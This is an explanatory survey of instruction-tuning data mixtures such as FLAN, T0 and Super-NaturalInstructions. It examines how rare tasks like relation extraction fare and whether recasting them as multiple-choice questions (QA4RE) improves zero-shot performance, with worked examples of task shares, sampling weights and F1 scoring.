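# Instruction-Tuning Task Mixtures and Rare Tasks: Does Recasting a Task in a Common Format Help?

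## Instruction tuning, task types and zero-shot testing

Instruction tuning is the further training of a pretrained language model on many tasks, each written as an instruction with its answer. A model that has only learned to continue text learns to do what a user asks, often including kinds of tasks that were not in the training. Question answering makes up a large part of most instruction-tuning collections, while other tasks, such as relation extraction, hardly appear in them. Relation extraction means deciding which relation from a fixed list a sentence states between two named entities. How well does a tuned model do on tasks that were rare in its training, and does it do better if a rare task is rewritten to look like a common one?

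### From pretraining to instruction tuning

In pretraining, a model processes a very large body of text and, at each position, assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or a piece of one). An optimiser then adjusts the model's parameters to make the actual next token more probable. Before any instruction tuning, the model is called a base model, and it has not been trained specifically to follow instructions. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021) started from a Google base model with 137 billion parameters, pretrained on a corpus of 2.49 trillion tokens of web pages, dialogue and Wikipedia. When asked to translate "The dog runs." into French, the base model continued with "The dog runs after the cat".

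A base model may still have been trained on examples of a task. Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) point out in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* that many websites consist of trivia questions with their answers, which is the same data one would use to train question answering. A task can therefore be rare in instruction tuning but fairly common in pretraining, which complicates every later claim that a model performed a task "without training".

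Researchers mostly build instruction-tuning data out of datasets that already exist. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes this as the usual first step, with model-written instructions as a way to add variety. The conversion needs only a pattern with slots. Take natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. An item in such a dataset has a premise, a hypothesis and a numerical label, and one of the patterns that Sanh and colleagues give turns an invented item into an instruction like this:

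| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Premise | The ferry left at noon. |
| Hypothesis | The ferry left before dark. |
| Label | 0 (the hypothesis follows) |
| **Instruction** | If "The ferry left at noon" is true, is it also true that "The ferry left before dark"? |
| **Answer** | Yes |

Wei and colleagues wrote ten templates for each of their 62 datasets. A few of the ten reverse the task, so a dataset of film reviews with ratings also yields requests to write a review.

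Training on these pairs is still next-token prediction, with one change. Iyer, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *OPT-IML*, a set of instruction-tuned models from Meta, write the quantity that training makes small as

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_i \sum_j \log p_\theta(t_{ij} \mid s_i, t_{i,<j})$$

Here *s* is the instruction with its input, *t* is the answer, *i* runs over examples and *j* over the tokens of each answer. The sum includes only answer tokens. For the ferry item, training raises the probability of "Yes" given the question, but doesn't train the model to predict the question itself. The training is also short, at about 2 billion tokens, or 0.6% of the number Iyer and colleagues report for pretraining the same model. It therefore seems more natural to think of instruction tuning as drawing out abilities the model already has than as building new ones, though the small number of tokens doesn't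 prove this.

A training mixture is the set of datasets used in instruction tuning and the rate at which each is sampled. A task type is a group of datasets for the same kind of work, such as summarisation. Its task share is its fraction of the mixture, which should be stated with its unit because it depends heavily on whether one counts datasets, tasks or training examples. Wei and colleagues had 200 training items from one inference dataset, CommitmentBank, and 30,000 from a question-answering dataset, Natural Questions. The two have equal shares if one counts datasets. But the sampling rule gave no dataset extra weight for items beyond its first 3,000, so a mixture with both would draw on Natural Questions fifteen times as often as CommitmentBank.

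### Why tests hold out a whole task type

A zero-shot test gives the model an instruction and an input, with no solved examples in the prompt. It is harder to decide what the model should not have seen before the test. Iyer and colleagues use three kinds of test data, from most to least similar to the training data: new items from a training dataset, a new dataset of a task type that was in training, and a dataset whose whole task type was absent from training.

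If a model trained on one inference dataset does well on another, its grasp of inference carries over to new sentences. But both datasets test whether one sentence follows from another, perhaps in nearly the same words, so the result doesn't show whether the model can follow an unfamiliar instruction to do an unfamiliar task. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, explains that this is harder because the model has to generalise across tasks as well as across the inputs within each task. Wei and colleagues therefore count a dataset as unseen only if no dataset of its type was used in the tuning. This takes a lot of compute, because each held-out task type needs its own model, tuned on all the other types.

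Even so, the task types overlap. Two sentences that paraphrase each other also follow from each other, so Wei and colleagues removed paraphrase datasets from training when they tested inference, and inference datasets when they tested paraphrase. Sanh and colleagues held out sentence completion because it might be too close to inference, which they were also holding out. They call the division into tasks "fuzzy" and say that they grouped datasets more by format than by the skill required. If format defines the types, a held-out type may require a skill that the model has already learned from other types.

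Relation extraction is so rare in instruction tuning that it is almost a held-out task type, even though no one removed it. In *Aligning Instruction Tasks Unlocks Large Language Models as Zero-Shot Relation Extractors*, Zhang, Jiménez Gutiérrez and Su (2023) report that such tasks make up less than 0.5% of those used to train FLAN-T5, a family of instruction-tuned models from Google. They introduced QA4RE, which rewrites relation extraction as a multiple-choice question.

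### Rare skill, rare wording, rare answer format

"Rare task" can mean several things, and arguments about rare tasks often switch between these meanings. Iyer and colleagues print one item as it appears in four collections, all of which require the same reasoning. The item states that someone set off a bomb, and the model must choose the likelier of two possible effects. One collection explains the task at length and requires "1" or "2" as the answer. Two others give the request in a short phrase and require the chosen effect to be written out. The fourth gives only the statement and the two options, with no instruction.

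A *rare skill* is one that the training mixture seldom requires in any form. For example, judging cause and effect is rare if no dataset in the mixture requires it, even if the prompt looks familiar.

A *rare wording* is an unfamiliar way of asking for a familiar task. In *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023) had 36 graduate students in language processing write instructions for benchmark tasks, then compared these with instructions from the models' training data. Across five models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, the new wordings lowered overall accuracy by 2.2 to 5.6 points. Two of the models lost 14 points or more on classification with several classes, while scores on a large multiple-choice exam hardly changed. These models are now small and old, and the size of the effect may not carry over to current ones.

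A *rare answer format* is an unfamiliar form of output, such as a letter where the training answers were phrases. Wei and colleagues note a similar problem in base models, which can spread their probability over many ways of saying "yes", so that "yes" itself looks less likely than it should. To avoid this, they list the permitted answers in the prompt. Sun and colleagues found that on seven datasets, the largest FLAN-T5 model did better with an instruction for the wrong task, taken from its training data, than with a correct instruction it had not been trained on. The wrong instruction specified the same form of output. Perhaps the familiar form helped more than an accurate description did, but familiar wording could explain the result equally well.

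### Relation extraction in two forms

Relation extraction is used in practice to fill a database of facts from running text. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2017), in *Position-aware Attention and Supervised Data Improve Slot Filling*, give the example of a newspaper sentence about a man whose survivors include a former wife, a sportswriter at the Times. A system should extract the fact that the two were married, the woman's job and her employer. The same group released TACRED, which became a standard test set. Each item consists of a sentence, two marked entities with their types (person, city and so on) and one of 42 labels (Stoica, Platanios and Póczos, 2021, *Re-TACRED*). Forty-one labels name a relation, and the no-relation label means that none of those relations holds between the two entities.

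Here is an invented item:

> Ana Silva of Porto spoke to reporters.

The entities are Ana Silva, a person, and Porto, a city. Most of the 42 labels make no sense for such a pair, since a person has no headquarters and a city is nobody's spouse. Four remain: city of birth, city of death, city of residence and no relation. The direct prompt lists these labels and asks for one of them. In slightly simplified wording:

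```
Classify the relationship between the two entities.
Possible relationships:
- per:city_of_birth
- per:city_of_death
- per:cities_of_residence
- no_relation

Sentence: Ana Silva of Porto spoke to reporters.
Entity 1: Ana Silva
Entity 2: Porto
Relationship:
```

QA4RE puts the same item as a lettered question:

```
Which option can be inferred from the sentence?

Sentence: Ana Silva of Porto spoke to reporters.
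A. Ana Silva was born in the city Porto
B. Ana Silva died in the city Porto
C. Ana Silva lives in the city Porto
D. Ana Silva has no known relations to Porto
Option:
```

The correct answer is residence, which is `per:cities_of_residence` in the direct prompt and C in the lettered question. A strict reader might object that "of Porto" doesn't necessarily mean that Silva lives there. Real items have similar ambiguities. *TACRED Revisited* (Alt, Gabryszak and Hennig, 2020) reports only moderate agreement among the crowd workers who labelled TACRED, with a kappa of 0.54, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

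Each option in the lettered question comes from a template, a sentence pattern that puts a relation label into words. For example, the template for `per:cities_of_residence` is "X lives in the city Y". The rewriting turns coded labels into English sentences, moves the two entities into the answer options, changes the request to one about what can be inferred, and reduces the output to a letter, but the skill stays the same. Ni, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness to Instructions of Large Language Models*, ask about the same sentences in both forms, with four wordings of each instruction. This comparison rules out easier sentences as the cause of any difference between the forms, but it can't separate the effect of wording from that of answer format, because both change together.

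### Precision, recall and F1

Most scores for relation extraction are F1 scores, computed in a way that a newcomer would probably not guess because of the no-relation option. *Probing Linguistic Features of Sentence-Level Representations in Neural Relation Extraction* (2020) reports that 79.5% of TACRED items have no relation, against 17.4% in SemEval 2010 Task 8, another common test set. A program that always answered "no relation" would therefore be right on about four in five TACRED items without extracting any relations. Individual relations can also be very scarce. *Beyond the Numbers* (2024) counts 742 TACRED items for city of residence, 227 for city of death and 103 for city of birth, together about 1% of the dataset.

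So the usual score gives no credit for correct no-relation answers. Suppose a model labels 100 items, of which 20 state a relation:

| | Right relation | Wrong relation | "No relation" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items with a relation | 12 | 3 | 5 | 20 |
| Items without one | – | 9 | 71 | 80 |

Precision is the fraction of the relations named by the model that are correct. The model named 12 + 3 + 9 = 24 and got 12 right, so precision is 50%. Recall is the fraction of the relations really there that the model found: 12 of 20, or 60%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

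$$F1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 0.6}{0.5 + 0.6} \approx 0.545$$

F1 leaves out the 71 correct no-relation answers but includes the 9 relations that the model predicted where none existed, since they lower precision. Because F1 is a harmonic mean, it also stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so a model that does badly on either one gets a low score. A model that always named a relation, and found all 20 real ones, would have 100% recall, 20% precision and an F1 of only 33%. The program that always answers "no relation" has an F1 of zero.

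Micro F1, used here, pools the counts over all relations before dividing. Zhang and colleagues report QA4RE results this way and exclude the no-relation option from the calculation. *Knowledge-Enhanced Relation Extraction Dataset* (2022) includes no-relation items in its micro F1. Counting "no relation" as another label would raise the score of the model in the table from 54.5% to 83%, so F1 figures from different papers are comparable only if the papers treat no-relation items the same way.

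### The alignment hypothesis

The alignment hypothesis is that an instruction-tuned model does better on a rare task when the task is rewritten in a format common in the model's training mixture. "Alignment" here refers to matching formats, not human values. In the Ana Silva example, the hypothesis predicts that a model trained heavily on question answering and almost never on relation extraction will choose C more reliably than it will write `per:cities_of_residence`.

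If recasting a task as a multiple-choice question helps, the gain may come from the match with the training format or from something else about the rewritten prompt. "Lives in the city" may be easier to understand than a database label, and answering with a single letter leaves less room for a misspelt or made-up answer. Zhang and colleagues ask whether the templates alone might account for the improvement. The two explanations lead to different predictions. If practice on the format is the cause, adding multiple-choice questions to a training mixture, with all else fixed, should widen the advantage of the multiple-choice version. If clearer options are the cause, that version should also help a model whose tuning included hardly any multiple-choice questions.

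## What the FLAN, T0 and later training mixtures contain

The alignment hypothesis depends on question answering being common in the training data and relation extraction being rare. The evidence comes from counts of the tasks in collections that researchers released in 2021 and 2022. Relation extraction is rare however one counts, but the share of question answering is much less certain. In the T0 collection, it is either 27% or 53%, depending on which datasets are classed as question answering.

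### Where the data came from

The name FLAN covers two collections, one from 2021 and one from 2022. For the first, Wei and colleagues sorted 62 public datasets from the TensorFlow Datasets library into 12 clusters. Summarisation is the largest cluster, with 11 datasets, followed by translation with eight and natural language inference with seven. Question answering is split across four clusters, with six datasets in reading comprehension (answering from a passage), three in closed-book question answering (answering without one), two in reading comprehension with common sense, and two in miscellaneous.

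T0 is an 11-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model from BigScience, an open research project. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* describes the public call for prompts that began its data collection. Thirty-six people from 24 institutions contributed, producing 2,073 prompts for 177 datasets. The T0 experiments use 62 of these datasets, in 12 task types. Sanh and colleagues left out datasets in languages other than English, structured annotations such as parse trees, and datasets that need specialist knowledge, such as biomedicine. These exclusions may explain why T0's data has no relation extraction, since relation labels are a structured annotation and some relation extraction datasets are biomedical.

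They also kept four task types out of training for testing: natural language inference, sentence completion, coreference resolution (working out what a pronoun refers to) and word sense disambiguation. They chose inference partly because most people can do it without having learned it as a task, so it seemed fair to ask the same of a model.

*Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) is a later and much larger collection, with 1,616 tasks of 76 types in 55 languages from 88 contributors. Each task has a written definition, 57 words long on average, and a few correct and incorrect examples. Some tasks come from published datasets. Others reuse the intermediate steps of crowdsourcing projects, such as rating the quality of a question, and a few are synthetic, such as finding the longest palindrome in a string. A "task" here is narrower than a dataset, so the inference dataset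 MultiNLI supplies four.

The second FLAN collection combines most of the earlier ones. *The Flan Collection* (Longpre, Hou and colleagues, 2023) lists its sources as the 2021 collection, the T0 prompt pool and Super-NaturalInstructions, plus further datasets for reasoning, dialogue and writing programs. The mixture has 1,836 tasks and about 15 million examples, and was used to fine-tune FLAN-T5, the open model family on which the case for QA4RE relies most.

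The published counts also include the collection used in *MetaICL*, although it is not instruction tuning in the strict sense. Min, Lewis and colleagues (2021) trained each of their models on part of a pool of 142 datasets. They used no templates and gave the model 16 solved examples of each task instead of an instruction, so it learned to infer the task from the examples.

The training data for InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following model of 2022, is the hardest to compare. Wang and colleagues list 14,378 instructions in only ten task types, a division they call very coarse. In the QA4RE paper, Zhang and colleagues put question answering at around 12–15% of InstructGPT's tasks, but outsiders can't check that figure because OpenAI has not released the data. Collections written by language models have no source datasets to count, so someone has to classify the examples one at a time.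 Longpre and colleagues list one such collection, Self-Instruct from December 2022, with 82,000 examples and an unknown number of tasks.

### The published shares

Zhang and colleagues counted relation extraction and question answering in four collections. Their shares are by task, which for T0, FLAN and MetaICL means by dataset:

| Collection | Tasks counted | Relation extraction | Question answering |
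|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | 62 | 0% | 27.4% |
| FLAN (2021) | 62 | 0% | 21% |
| MetaICL | 142 | 0% | 28.9% |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 1,731 | under 0.5% | over 12% |

The T0 row includes 62 datasets, but the main model trained on only 39 of them. Another 11 were for testing, counting the three rounds of the inference dataset ANLI separately. Only two variants of the model trained on the other 12. T0+ adds the datasets that OpenAI had used to test GPT-3, and T0++ also adds most of the SuperGLUE benchmark.

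As it turns out, this matters less than the definition of question answering. The figure of 27.4% is 17 out of 62, and 17 is exactly the number of datasets that Sanh and colleagues label as multiple-choice question answering. They label another ten as extractive (the answer is a phrase copied from a passage) and six as closed-book. Here are the counts with and without those 16 datasets:

| Datasets | Number | Multiple-choice only | All question answering |
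|---|---|---|---|
| T0 training data | 39 | 11 (28%) | 21 (54%) |
| T0+ training data | 49 | 15 (31%) | 30 (61%) |
| T0++ training data | 55 | 17 (31%) | 33 (60%) |
| All, including test data | 62 | 17 (27%) | 33 (53%) |

Counting only the 39 datasets T0 trained on changes the multiple-choice share by less than one percentage point. Including the other kinds of question answering roughly doubles the share.

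The FLAN figure seems to use the wider definition, since 13 of FLAN's 62 datasets (21%) involve answering questions in any form. Under T0's labels, only five FLAN datasets (8%) are multiple-choice question answering: BoolQ, MultiRC, OpenBookQA, CosmosQA and PIQA. The published table therefore makes the T0 and FLAN shares look similar, but T0's is well over twice as large on either definition, at 27% against 8% for multiple choice and 53% against 21% for all question answering.

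Even T0's labels are not fully consistent. Sanh and colleagues explain that ARC, a set of school science questions, belongs under multiple choice because each question comes with options, but their list puts both of its parts under closed-book. HotpotQA normally provides passages to read, but it is also listed as closed-book because the passages were too long for the model's input. Sanh and colleagues thought it would make more sense to divide tasks by content, so that a history exam and a physics exam would be different tasks, but they found no workable way to do this.

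The 21% also doesn't apply to any single FLAN model, because each held-out task type had a separate model. The training data for the model that tested inference excluded the inference and paraphrase datasets, so question answering made up about 25% of the remaining datasets. The training data for the model that tested reading comprehension excluded eight question-answering datasets, which lowered question answering's share to about 9%.

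MetaICL is a more extreme case. Min and colleagues report seven ways of dividing their 142 datasets into training and test tasks, and the largest training set has 61 of them. In one division, all 37 training tasks are question answering, while another has 33 training tasks and no question answering among them. The 28.9% is question answering's share of the full pool, and it is probably too low. The division with 37 question-answering tasks for training has 22 different ones for testing, so the pool must hold at least 59, or 41.5%.

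Zhang and colleagues give 1,731 tasks for Super-NaturalInstructions, while Wang and colleagues give 1,616. The task numbers in the collection run to at least 1,728, with gaps, so 1,731 may come from the numbering or from a later version. The choice of total has little effect on the comparison between relation extraction and question answering. Of 1,616 tasks, at most eight (under 0.5%) are relation extraction and at least 194 (over 12%) are question answering, a ratio of at least 24 to one. The 1,616 tasks include 154 that Wang and colleagues set aside for testing. They also removed from training every task that shared a source dataset with a test task, which left 1,271 training tasks for the multilingual model and 757 for the English one.

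### From a share of tasks to a share of examples

A model trains on examples drawn from its datasets at certain rates, and the rates can change the shares a great deal. FLAN (2021) keeps at most 30,000 training items per dataset. With the limit of 3,000 on sampling weight mentioned earlier, the probability of drawing the next example from dataset *d*, which has *n* items, is

$$p_d = \frac{\min(n_d,\ 3000)}{\sum_e \min(n_e,\ 3000)}$$

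where the sum runs over all datasets in the mixture. Consider a mixture of six real FLAN datasets, three of them question answering:

| Dataset | Task type | Training items | Sampling weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Question answering | 9,227 | 3,000 |
| Natural Questions | Question answering | 30,000 | 3,000 |
| TriviaQA | Question answering | 30,000 | 3,000 |
| CommitmentBank | Inference | 200 | 200 |
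| COPA | Common sense | 350 | 350 |
| StoryCloze | Common sense | 1,671 | 1,671 |

Question answering makes up 50% of this mixture by dataset, 97% by training items (69,227 of 71,448) and 80% by sampled examples (9,000 of 11,221), which are what the model trains on. The case is extreme because the other three datasets are all small. Replacing them with HellaSwag, PIQA and the second round of ANLI, which have at least 16,000 items each, would bring every dataset to the limit and lower the sampled share to 50%. So for FLAN, a count of datasets is a fair guide to the sampled shares of large datasets but overstates those of small ones. This matters especially for rare tasks, because a task type with one small dataset is rarer in training than its place on the list suggests.

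A count of datasets is a poorer guide to the training mixture for T0 than for FLAN. Sanh and colleagues sampled each dataset in proportion to its size, and the sizes differ by a factor of about a hundred. A dataset with 400,000 examples gets a hundred times the weight of one with 4,000, whereas FLAN would weight the two equally. A limit applies only to datasets with more than 500,000 examples, each of which counts as 500,000 divided by its number of templates. A dataset with 600,000 examples and ten templates therefore counts as 50,000, an eighth of the weight of one with 400,000. So neither 27% nor 54% is the fraction of T0's training examples that were questions and answers, which can't be calculated without the size of every dataset.

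Super-NaturalInstructions avoids most of this by capping each task at 6,500 examples. The average task has 3,106, so even the largest has only about twice as many, and a task type's share of tasks should usually be close to its share of examples.

Task counts can also misrepresent the training mix when collections are merged. Super-NaturalInstructions supplies 1,556 of the 1,836 tasks in the 2022 FLAN collection, or 85%, but its roughly 5 million examples are at most about a third of the merged collection's 15 million before any reweighting. T0's prompt pool supplies far fewer tasks but has 12 million examples, many of them questions. Question answering's share of FLAN-T5's training is therefore probably well above its 12% share of Super-NaturalInstructions tasks. Longpre and colleagues also adjusted the balance between sources, and scores on all their tests were lower without that step.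 They warn that a model may stop gaining from extra tasks if too many come from one source, and name Super-NaturalInstructions as an example.

Relation extraction also appears to be rare in this mixture when one counts examples instead of tasks. It makes up under 0.5% of the 1,836 tasks, or nine at most. If all nine came from Super-NaturalInstructions and had the maximum of 6,500 examples, they would provide 58,500 of the 15 million examples, or about 0.4%. With tasks of average size, the share would be about 0.2%. Reweighting the sources could change these figures somewhat, but would hardly make relation extraction common.

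Comparing task totals between collections is less reliable. Longpre and colleagues list about 2,067 of the 2,207 tasks in Meta's OPT-IML collection as also present in their own, which has only 1,836. This is possible only because the two groups define "task" differently, as Longpre and colleagues point out. They also give their own total as 1,836 in most places but 1,873 in the description of one experiment.

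Answer length also affects how much each task contributes to training. The OPT-IML loss given earlier sums over the tokens of each answer, so a 50-token summary contributes 50 terms and a one-token "yes" contributes one. With such a loss, summarisation and translation make up more of the training signal than their share of examples implies, and multiple-choice questions make up less.

### Questions outside question answering

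The alignment hypothesis is about formats, but the published shares are for task types, and many tasks not listed as question answering are also phrased as questions. One of Wei and colleagues' sample instructions for sentiment analysis is "Is the sentiment of this movie review positive or negative?" In a T0 prompt for paraphrase detection, the user poses as a Quora administrator who wants to know whether two posts contain the same question and can be merged.

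T0 trained on five sentiment and three paraphrase datasets. If all eight have question templates, then 29 of the 39 training datasets (74%) are phrased as questions at least some of the time, compared with 21 (54%) labeled as question answering. Counting FLAN's four sentiment and three paraphrase datasets the same way would raise its figure from 13 to 20 of 62 (32%). Adding its seven inference datasets, whose templates ask whether the second statement follows from the first, would bring the total to 27 (44%). These are upper limits because each dataset has several templates, some of which give a command or leave a sentence to complete. An exact figure for items would require sorting every template and weighting it by how often the model trained on it.

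T0 has about eight prompts per dataset, of which 5.7 on average are for the dataset's original task. The other 29% are for different tasks, such as writing a plausible question for a given answer. A question-answering dataset therefore also trains the model to write questions, so its full weight shouldn't be counted as training in answering them.

Similarly, a label of 0% for relation extraction may hide some related practice. FLAN includes WebNLG, in which the model writes sentences from stored facts, each made up of two entities and the relation between them. FLAN has reversed templates for many datasets, and one for WebNLG would have the model extract the facts from a sentence, which is close to relation extraction. T0's training data includes WikiHop, whose questions name one entity and a relation and ask for the other entity. Neither dataset requires the model to choose a relation from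 a fixed list, so the zeros in the table are correct as labels, but they are weaker evidence that the model had no practice in connecting entities with relations.

Multiple choice is even more common. Wei and colleagues listed the permitted answers in their classification prompts. The clusters for inference, common sense, sentiment, paraphrase and coreference contain 21 datasets in which the answer is one of a few choices. If the prompts for all 21 list the options, about a third of the FLAN datasets are in multiple-choice form though they are not labeled as question answering.

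However, FLAN's printed examples mark the options with dashes, where QA4RE uses letters, and the correct output is the text of the chosen option. Sanh and colleagues likewise removed prompts that required numerical indexing, in favour of answers in natural language. Super-NaturalInstructions includes some single-character answers, such as "A" or "B" in one coreference task and "1" or "0" in one inference task. Choosing from a list was therefore common across these collections, but answering with a letter, as QA4RE requires, may have been much less common.

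## The view that many varied tasks are enough

Early training mixtures contained almost no relation extraction, but on one view this hardly matters. A person who has followed a thousand different instructions can usually follow the next one, and a model trained on many varied tasks may learn the same general skill of working out what an instruction requires. It could then extract relations the first time a user asked, and nobody would need to rewrite the task as a multiple-choice question or add it to the training data.

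If many varied tasks are enough, instruction tuning should raise scores on task types that were absent from training, and the scores should keep rising as the mixture grows. A new task's resemblance to the training tasks should matter little. Experiments from 2021 to 2023 found large gains on absent types and scores that were still rising at nearly 2,000 tasks, but they also found that resemblance mattered a great deal.

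### Results on held-out task types

Wei and colleagues made the best-known case for this view with FLAN, a 137-billion-parameter model. In zero-shot tests on task types held out of training, it beat GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter base model, on 20 of 25 datasets. That count is a little high because, for each dataset, they chose the instruction that did best on labelled development data.

A better measure of what tuning adds is the comparison with FLAN's own base model. The averages below come from the published scores for single datasets, and FLAN's scores are means over up to ten instructions:

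| Held-out task type | Datasets averaged | Base model | FLAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language inference | 5 | 47.0 | 56.2 |
| Reading comprehension | 3 | 60.9 | 77.4 |
| Closed-book question answering | 4 | 35.9 | 56.6 |
| Sentiment analysis | 4 | 63.5 | 88.6 |
| Translation | 6 | 10.0 | 31.0 |
| Common sense | 3 | 75.5 | 79.7 |
| Coreference | 3 | 68.0 | 69.5 |

Translation scores are BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100, and the others are mostly accuracy. The common-sense row leaves out PIQA, which Wei and colleagues flag for possible overlap with the pretraining data. The base model was given prompts written for GPT-3, so poorly suited prompts may explain part of each gap. Some held-out task types were also similar to types used in training. For example, the model tested on closed-book questions had been trained to answer questions about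 a passage.

The translation results give the best idea of what kind of improvement this was. From English to French, the base model scored 11.2 with no examples and 31.5 with five, while FLAN scored 32.9 with none. So the base model could already translate fairly well, and tuning mainly got it to do so on request. This suggests that tuning on other tasks may help with a rare task if the base model already has the skill, but it isn't evidence that such tuning can supply a skill the model lacks.

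To test whether FLAN learned to follow instructions or just benefited from practice on many tasks, Wei and colleagues tuned the base model on the same datasets without instructions, so that a translation item was only an English sentence and its French version. This model averaged 37.3 over inference, reading comprehension, closed-book questions and translation, against 55.2 for FLAN and about 38 for the base model. This is probably the strongest evidence for the view, since the tasks were the same and only the instructions differed. The model tuned without instructions may have scored low because it first saw instructions in the test, but a version given the dataset's name in place of an instruction, in both training and testing, still averaged only 47.0.

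T0 did similarly well at less than a tenth of the size. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* reports that T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets from its four held-out task types. It beat GPT-3 on every inference dataset, which its base model did not. T0 also outperformed a large base model on 13 of 14 tasks from BIG-bench, a community collection of difficult tests. These tasks, which include solving logic puzzles and telling true statements from common misconceptions, are perhaps the closest either study comes to testing a rare skill.

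The two studies found different results for small models. In the FLAN experiments, instruction tuning helped at 68 and 137 billion parameters but lowered scores on held-out task types at 8 billion and below. Wei and colleagues suggest that learning the roughly 40 training tasks used up the small models' capacity. Sanh and colleagues saw gains at 3 billion parameters, so tuning doesn't always hurt small models. They point to differences in pretraining and their more varied prompts as possible reasons for the different results.

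### What happens as the number of tasks grows

To test the effect of variety, Wei and colleagues held out inference, closed-book question answering and common sense, then added the seven remaining task types to the training mixture one at a time, largest first. The average score on the held-out types rose with every addition except sentiment analysis, and had not levelled off at seven. However, each new type also brought more datasets. Some of the gain came from this extra data, since using up to four datasets per type instead of one raised the average by almost 10% in a separate test with the seven types fixed.

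Sanh and colleagues increased the number of T0's training datasets from 39 to 49 and then to 55, and the median score rose at both steps on all five datasets they tested. But all five were inference datasets, because the largest mixture included the other traditional task types. They labeled nine of the first ten added datasets as question answering, so the result fits two explanations equally well: that variety helps, or that question answering is especially useful training.

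Wang and colleagues had far more tasks to work with. Using random subsets of the 757 English training tasks in Super-NaturalInstructions, they found that the score on unseen tasks grew log-linearly:

$$\text{score}(N) \approx a + b \log_2 N$$

Here *N* is the number of training tasks and *b* is the gain from each doubling. On ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap, their model with 3 billion parameters scored 48.4 with 128 tasks and about 54.3 with all 757, so *b* is about 2.3 points. If the trend continued, gaining another ten points would take about twenty times as many tasks, or some 15,000. Adding more examples of each task helped much less, and the score levelled off at 64 examples per task.

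These prompts contained two solved examples as well as a definition of the task, so the scores are not zero-shot. When Wang and colleagues trained and tested a model of the same size on definitions alone, it scored 45.0. The best result without training on the test tasks was 62.0, from an 11-billion-parameter model given the two examples. A model of that size trained on the test tasks reached 74.3.

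Iyer and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained a 30-billion-parameter model on between 16 and 1,024 tasks. With more tasks, scores rose most on held-out task types and new datasets of familiar types, and didn't change on tasks already in training. Zero-shot scores on held-out types also improved when they increased the number of task types from 4 to 93. The first four types already contained 673 tasks, so the improvement probably came partly from variety as well as from the number of tasks. But with five solved examples in the prompt, scores tended to fall as they added types.

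In the largest of these experiments, Longpre and colleagues trained FLAN-T5 models of five sizes on between 8 and 1,836 tasks. Scores on tasks that were in every mixture peaked at around 200 tasks and then declined, though the decline came later and was less steep for larger models. Scores on MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects, rose log-linearly with the number of tasks, and every model except the smallest scored highest with all 1,836.

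MMLU is a weak stand-in for a rare task because it consists of multiple-choice questions, and every mixture in the experiment included question answering. Its subjects may have been new, but the models had already trained on that form of task. A rising MMLU score is therefore weak evidence that the same models would get better at choosing among relation labels.

Two further results from Longpre and colleagues suggest that the kind of variety matters more than the number of tasks. When they removed the reversed tasks, the zero-shot MMLU score of a 3-billion-parameter model fell from 50.3 to 41.7, while its score on trained tasks stayed at 73.8. They also gave each data source equal weight and left out one source at a time. Leaving out Super-NaturalInstructions, which supplies most of the tasks, lowered the MMLU score only from 47.3 to 46.8, while leaving out the T0 datasets not already in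 FLAN lowered it to 44.7. They caution against assuming that using more than 1,800 tasks would bring further gains without attention to diversity and quality.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *ZeroPrompt*, compared more tasks with more examples of each task. They collected 1,110 tasks in Chinese, most of them from their company's own work on sales conversations. A typical task is to decide whether a customer is asking about the effects of a medicine. These are the scores on unseen tasks from the same business, on a scale where guessing scores 50:

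| Model parameters | 100 tasks, 128 examples per class | 80 tasks, 1,280 examples per class | 800 tasks, 128 examples per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 billion | 70.5 | 82.5 | 87.3 |
| 1.5 billion | 84.0 | 86.2 | 89.2 |
| 12 billion | 84.8 | 88.7 | 89.4 |

The last two columns use the same total number of examples. Spreading them over ten times as many tasks raised the smallest model's score by 4.8 points but the largest model's by only 0.7. Xu and colleagues emphasise that with 800 tasks the smallest model came close to the largest, so extra tasks can substitute for size. The same figures suggest that a large model has less to gain from extra tasks, though scores near 90 may leave little room for improvement. Wang and colleagues dispute the claim that size matters little once there are very many tasks, since their larger models kept improving.

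### Tasks that resemble text continuation

Wei and colleagues report that FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven common-sense and coreference datasets. They argue that an instruction is "largely redundant" for these tasks because they already take the form of finishing a sentence or paragraph, as in pretraining.

This fits the results on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most likely continuation of a passage and FLAN scored 56.4 against the base model's 57.0. It fits StoryCloze less well. That task also involves continuing a text, since the model picks the ending of a short story, but FLAN's score rose from 79.5 to 92.2.

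Sanh and colleagues tested the explanation on T0, which had also done worse than GPT-3 on HellaSwag and on Winogrande, a coreference dataset. Removing the instructions raised T0's median on HellaSwag from 33.65% to 57.93%, but made no substantial difference on Winogrande. So at least on HellaSwag, T0 had an ability that its scores with instructions didn't show. A model may likewise score low on a rare task because of the prompt, even if it has the skill.

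Relation extraction doesn't fall under this exception, at least in its usual form. Ordinary text rarely continues with a label such as `per:city_of_birth`, so the base model is unlikely to produce one without an instruction. If Wei and colleagues are right about why FLAN gained so little on text continuation, instruction tuning should help more with relation extraction.

### Whether the new task has to resemble the old ones

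The most serious limit on the view comes from Xu and colleagues' tests on less similar tasks. Adding business tasks to training still helped when they held out two of the six business task types. On public Chinese datasets, however, the average score did not rise steadily with the number of business tasks. Some types, such as classifying a speaker's intent, improved, but others, such as sentiment analysis, did not follow the same pattern. They conclude that extra tasks bring large gains only where the training and test tasks are similar in distribution, but leave open how to measure that similarity.

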